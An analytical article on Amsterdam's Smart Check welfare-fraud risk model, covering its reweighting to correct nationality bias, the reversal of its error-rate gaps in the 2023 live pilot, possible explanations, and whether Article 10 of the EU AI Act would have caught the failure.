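For the pre-pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

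The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing staff. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city reweighted its training data by nationality to correct the model. Among applicants labelled investigation worthy (the positives), it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the others, it did the reverse. In the usual version of this method, the weights give both groups the same share of positives. Suppose 1,000 Western records include 400 positives, and 1,000 non-Western records include 600. Multiplying the Western positives by 1.25 and the Western negatives by 0.83 gives about 500 of each. Swapping the two weights gives the same result for the non-Western records.

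Since nationality wasn't an input to the model, the weights could work only through features that differed between the groups. They also remove the whole difference in recorded positives, whether it came from biased caseworkers or from real differences between applications. Half the records in the example are still positive after weighting, which is a serious fault because the model would score applicants as though half of them needed investigating.

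The correction seemed to work on the pre-pilot data. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

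The city used the same data to find the bias and to confirm that it was gone, so the second test wasn't independent. The experts had also investigated the applications that the first model flagged. The reweighted model would have flagged some different people, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't mention a second round of investigations.

After reweighting, men were still wrongly flagged more often than women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city hadn't checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model made fair by migration background could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

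### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, but according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, it started in April. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article that draws on the city's final evaluation, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Caseworkers had previously flagged 7%.

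This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The sources disagree about whether the model was more efficient than the old method. Lighthouse found that the city investigated more people than before and that each investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem. The city's research site reports better performance than the old method and fewer false positives. Both accounts can't be true if the sources counted the same things, because more investigations with the same success rate produce more false positives. The sources also differ on whether caseworkers assessed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which would leave the city without a direct comparison.

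Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. The city said it stopped because it couldn't rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. It then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

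### Why did the gaps reverse?

The lenient threshold probably explains why the model flagged so many people, which the city could have fixed by raising it, but it doesn't explain the reversal well. If the pre-pilot applications resembled live ones, the threshold was just as wrong in that test. If the pre-pilot had many more positives than live use, the drop in positives should have hurt non-Dutch applicants. The model above, with FPRs of 26% and 34%, wrongly flags 13.7% of each group. If only 7% of each group were positive, it would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 32% of non-Dutch ones, but the pilot showed a gap in the other direction. A threshold can reverse a gap if one group's scores are more spread out than the other's, but testing for that requires error rates at several thresholds.

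Overcorrection could explain the result for nationality. The city had adjusted the weights until the gap nearly vanished in one dataset, and a correction fitted that closely could easily overshoot in another. It explains the result for sex less well, because the city never reweighted by sex and the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in the pre-pilot. Something else must have changed between the two tests, unless the swing was due to chance.

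The city could test for overcorrection by running the original model on the pilot's applicants. If that model also disadvantaged Dutch applicants, the weights couldn't be the cause. The city gave Lighthouse results for both models on all three datasets, but the methodology doesn't report this comparison. Even with the comparison, the labels would be incomplete for applicants whom only the original model flagged.

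Chance could account for much of the pilot's result because the numbers are small. Suppose 60% of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women. A 22% difference would then mean that about 135 women and 110 men were wrongly flagged, and the 95% interval would run from women being wrongly flagged 3% less often than men to 54% more often. The difference would be statistically significant only if more than about three quarters of the flags were wrong. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole shift in wrong flags from men to women, which would be borderline statistically significant if the pre-pilot produced as many wrong flags as the pilot in this example.

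In the pilot, enforcement staff reviewed the flagged applications, while ordinary staff handled the rest and passed on only those that worried them. The pilot therefore couldn't give a reliable false negative rate. Skipping the unflagged applicants doesn't distort the city's measure, which uses only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of each group, but the measure does depend on the reviewers being right about the flagged applications.

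There is some reason to doubt the labels used to judge the model in the pilot. According to Çapkurt, reviewers used a checklist to decide whether a flag was justified. One item was whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem, so the model influenced the labels used to judge it. Another was residence status, which could give reviewers an additional reason to confirm a flag on someone without Dutch nationality. A confirmed flag doesn't count as a false positive, so this could make non-Dutch applicants appear to be wrongly flagged less often than they were. The pilot also had more recorded mistakes about Dutch nationals and women, as the caseworkers had before it. That would make sense if staff were quicker to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch people and men, but it is only circumstantial evidence.

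The applicants may have changed too. The pilot began more than a year after the pre-pilot period ended and covered only a few months in spring and summer. Checking this would require comparing the 15 features of each group in the two periods, using individual records.

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing those records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Such totals can show that a threshold was too low or that a gap between groups reversed, but not whether a change in results came from different applicants or different labelling. A blind second review of a random sample of pilot applications, both flagged and unflagged, would have helped to distinguish the two.

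Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, but it saw no sign of this. A greater worry is that the city couldn't reproduce its split between training and test data. The city's new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions.

### Would Article 10 have caught it?

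Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test "high-risk" AI systems. The Act became law in 2024, after the pilot, but it would probably cover a similar model now, because its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Smart Check only recommended investigations, and the Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not those that profile people. Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check did profile people as defined in EU data protection law, and the AI Act uses the same definition.

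The article isn't in force for such systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to systems on this list from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

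Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for, and take steps to correct, biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights.

A strict assessor could have objected to Smart Check's training data on two of these grounds. More than half the records were positive in a city where caseworkers flagged 7% of people, and the labels were subjective. But the city could have replied that it had tested the model on nearly a year of recent applications from its own residents, asked experts to check the flags, and found and corrected a bias. The model failed even though these steps cover much of what Article 10 requires.

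Article 10 doesn't say which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law requires developers to make enough effort to detect and correct bias but leaves the method "completely undefined". An assessor who accepted the city's measure and its pre-pilot labels would probably have approved the reweighted model. To object, the assessor would have needed to ask for a fresh test set after the reweighting, or for labels from people who hadn't seen the model's reasons. Its general wording could support both demands, but Article 10 doesn't explicitly require either.

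The Omnibus also makes some bias tests easier, because its new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That wouldn't have changed much in Amsterdam, which already had its applicants' nationality and sex.

Monitoring the model in use exposed the problem, and a separate part of the Act requires developers to do this monitoring. Article 10 also does not cover the caseworkers who took over again when the pilot ended, because it applies only to AI systems.
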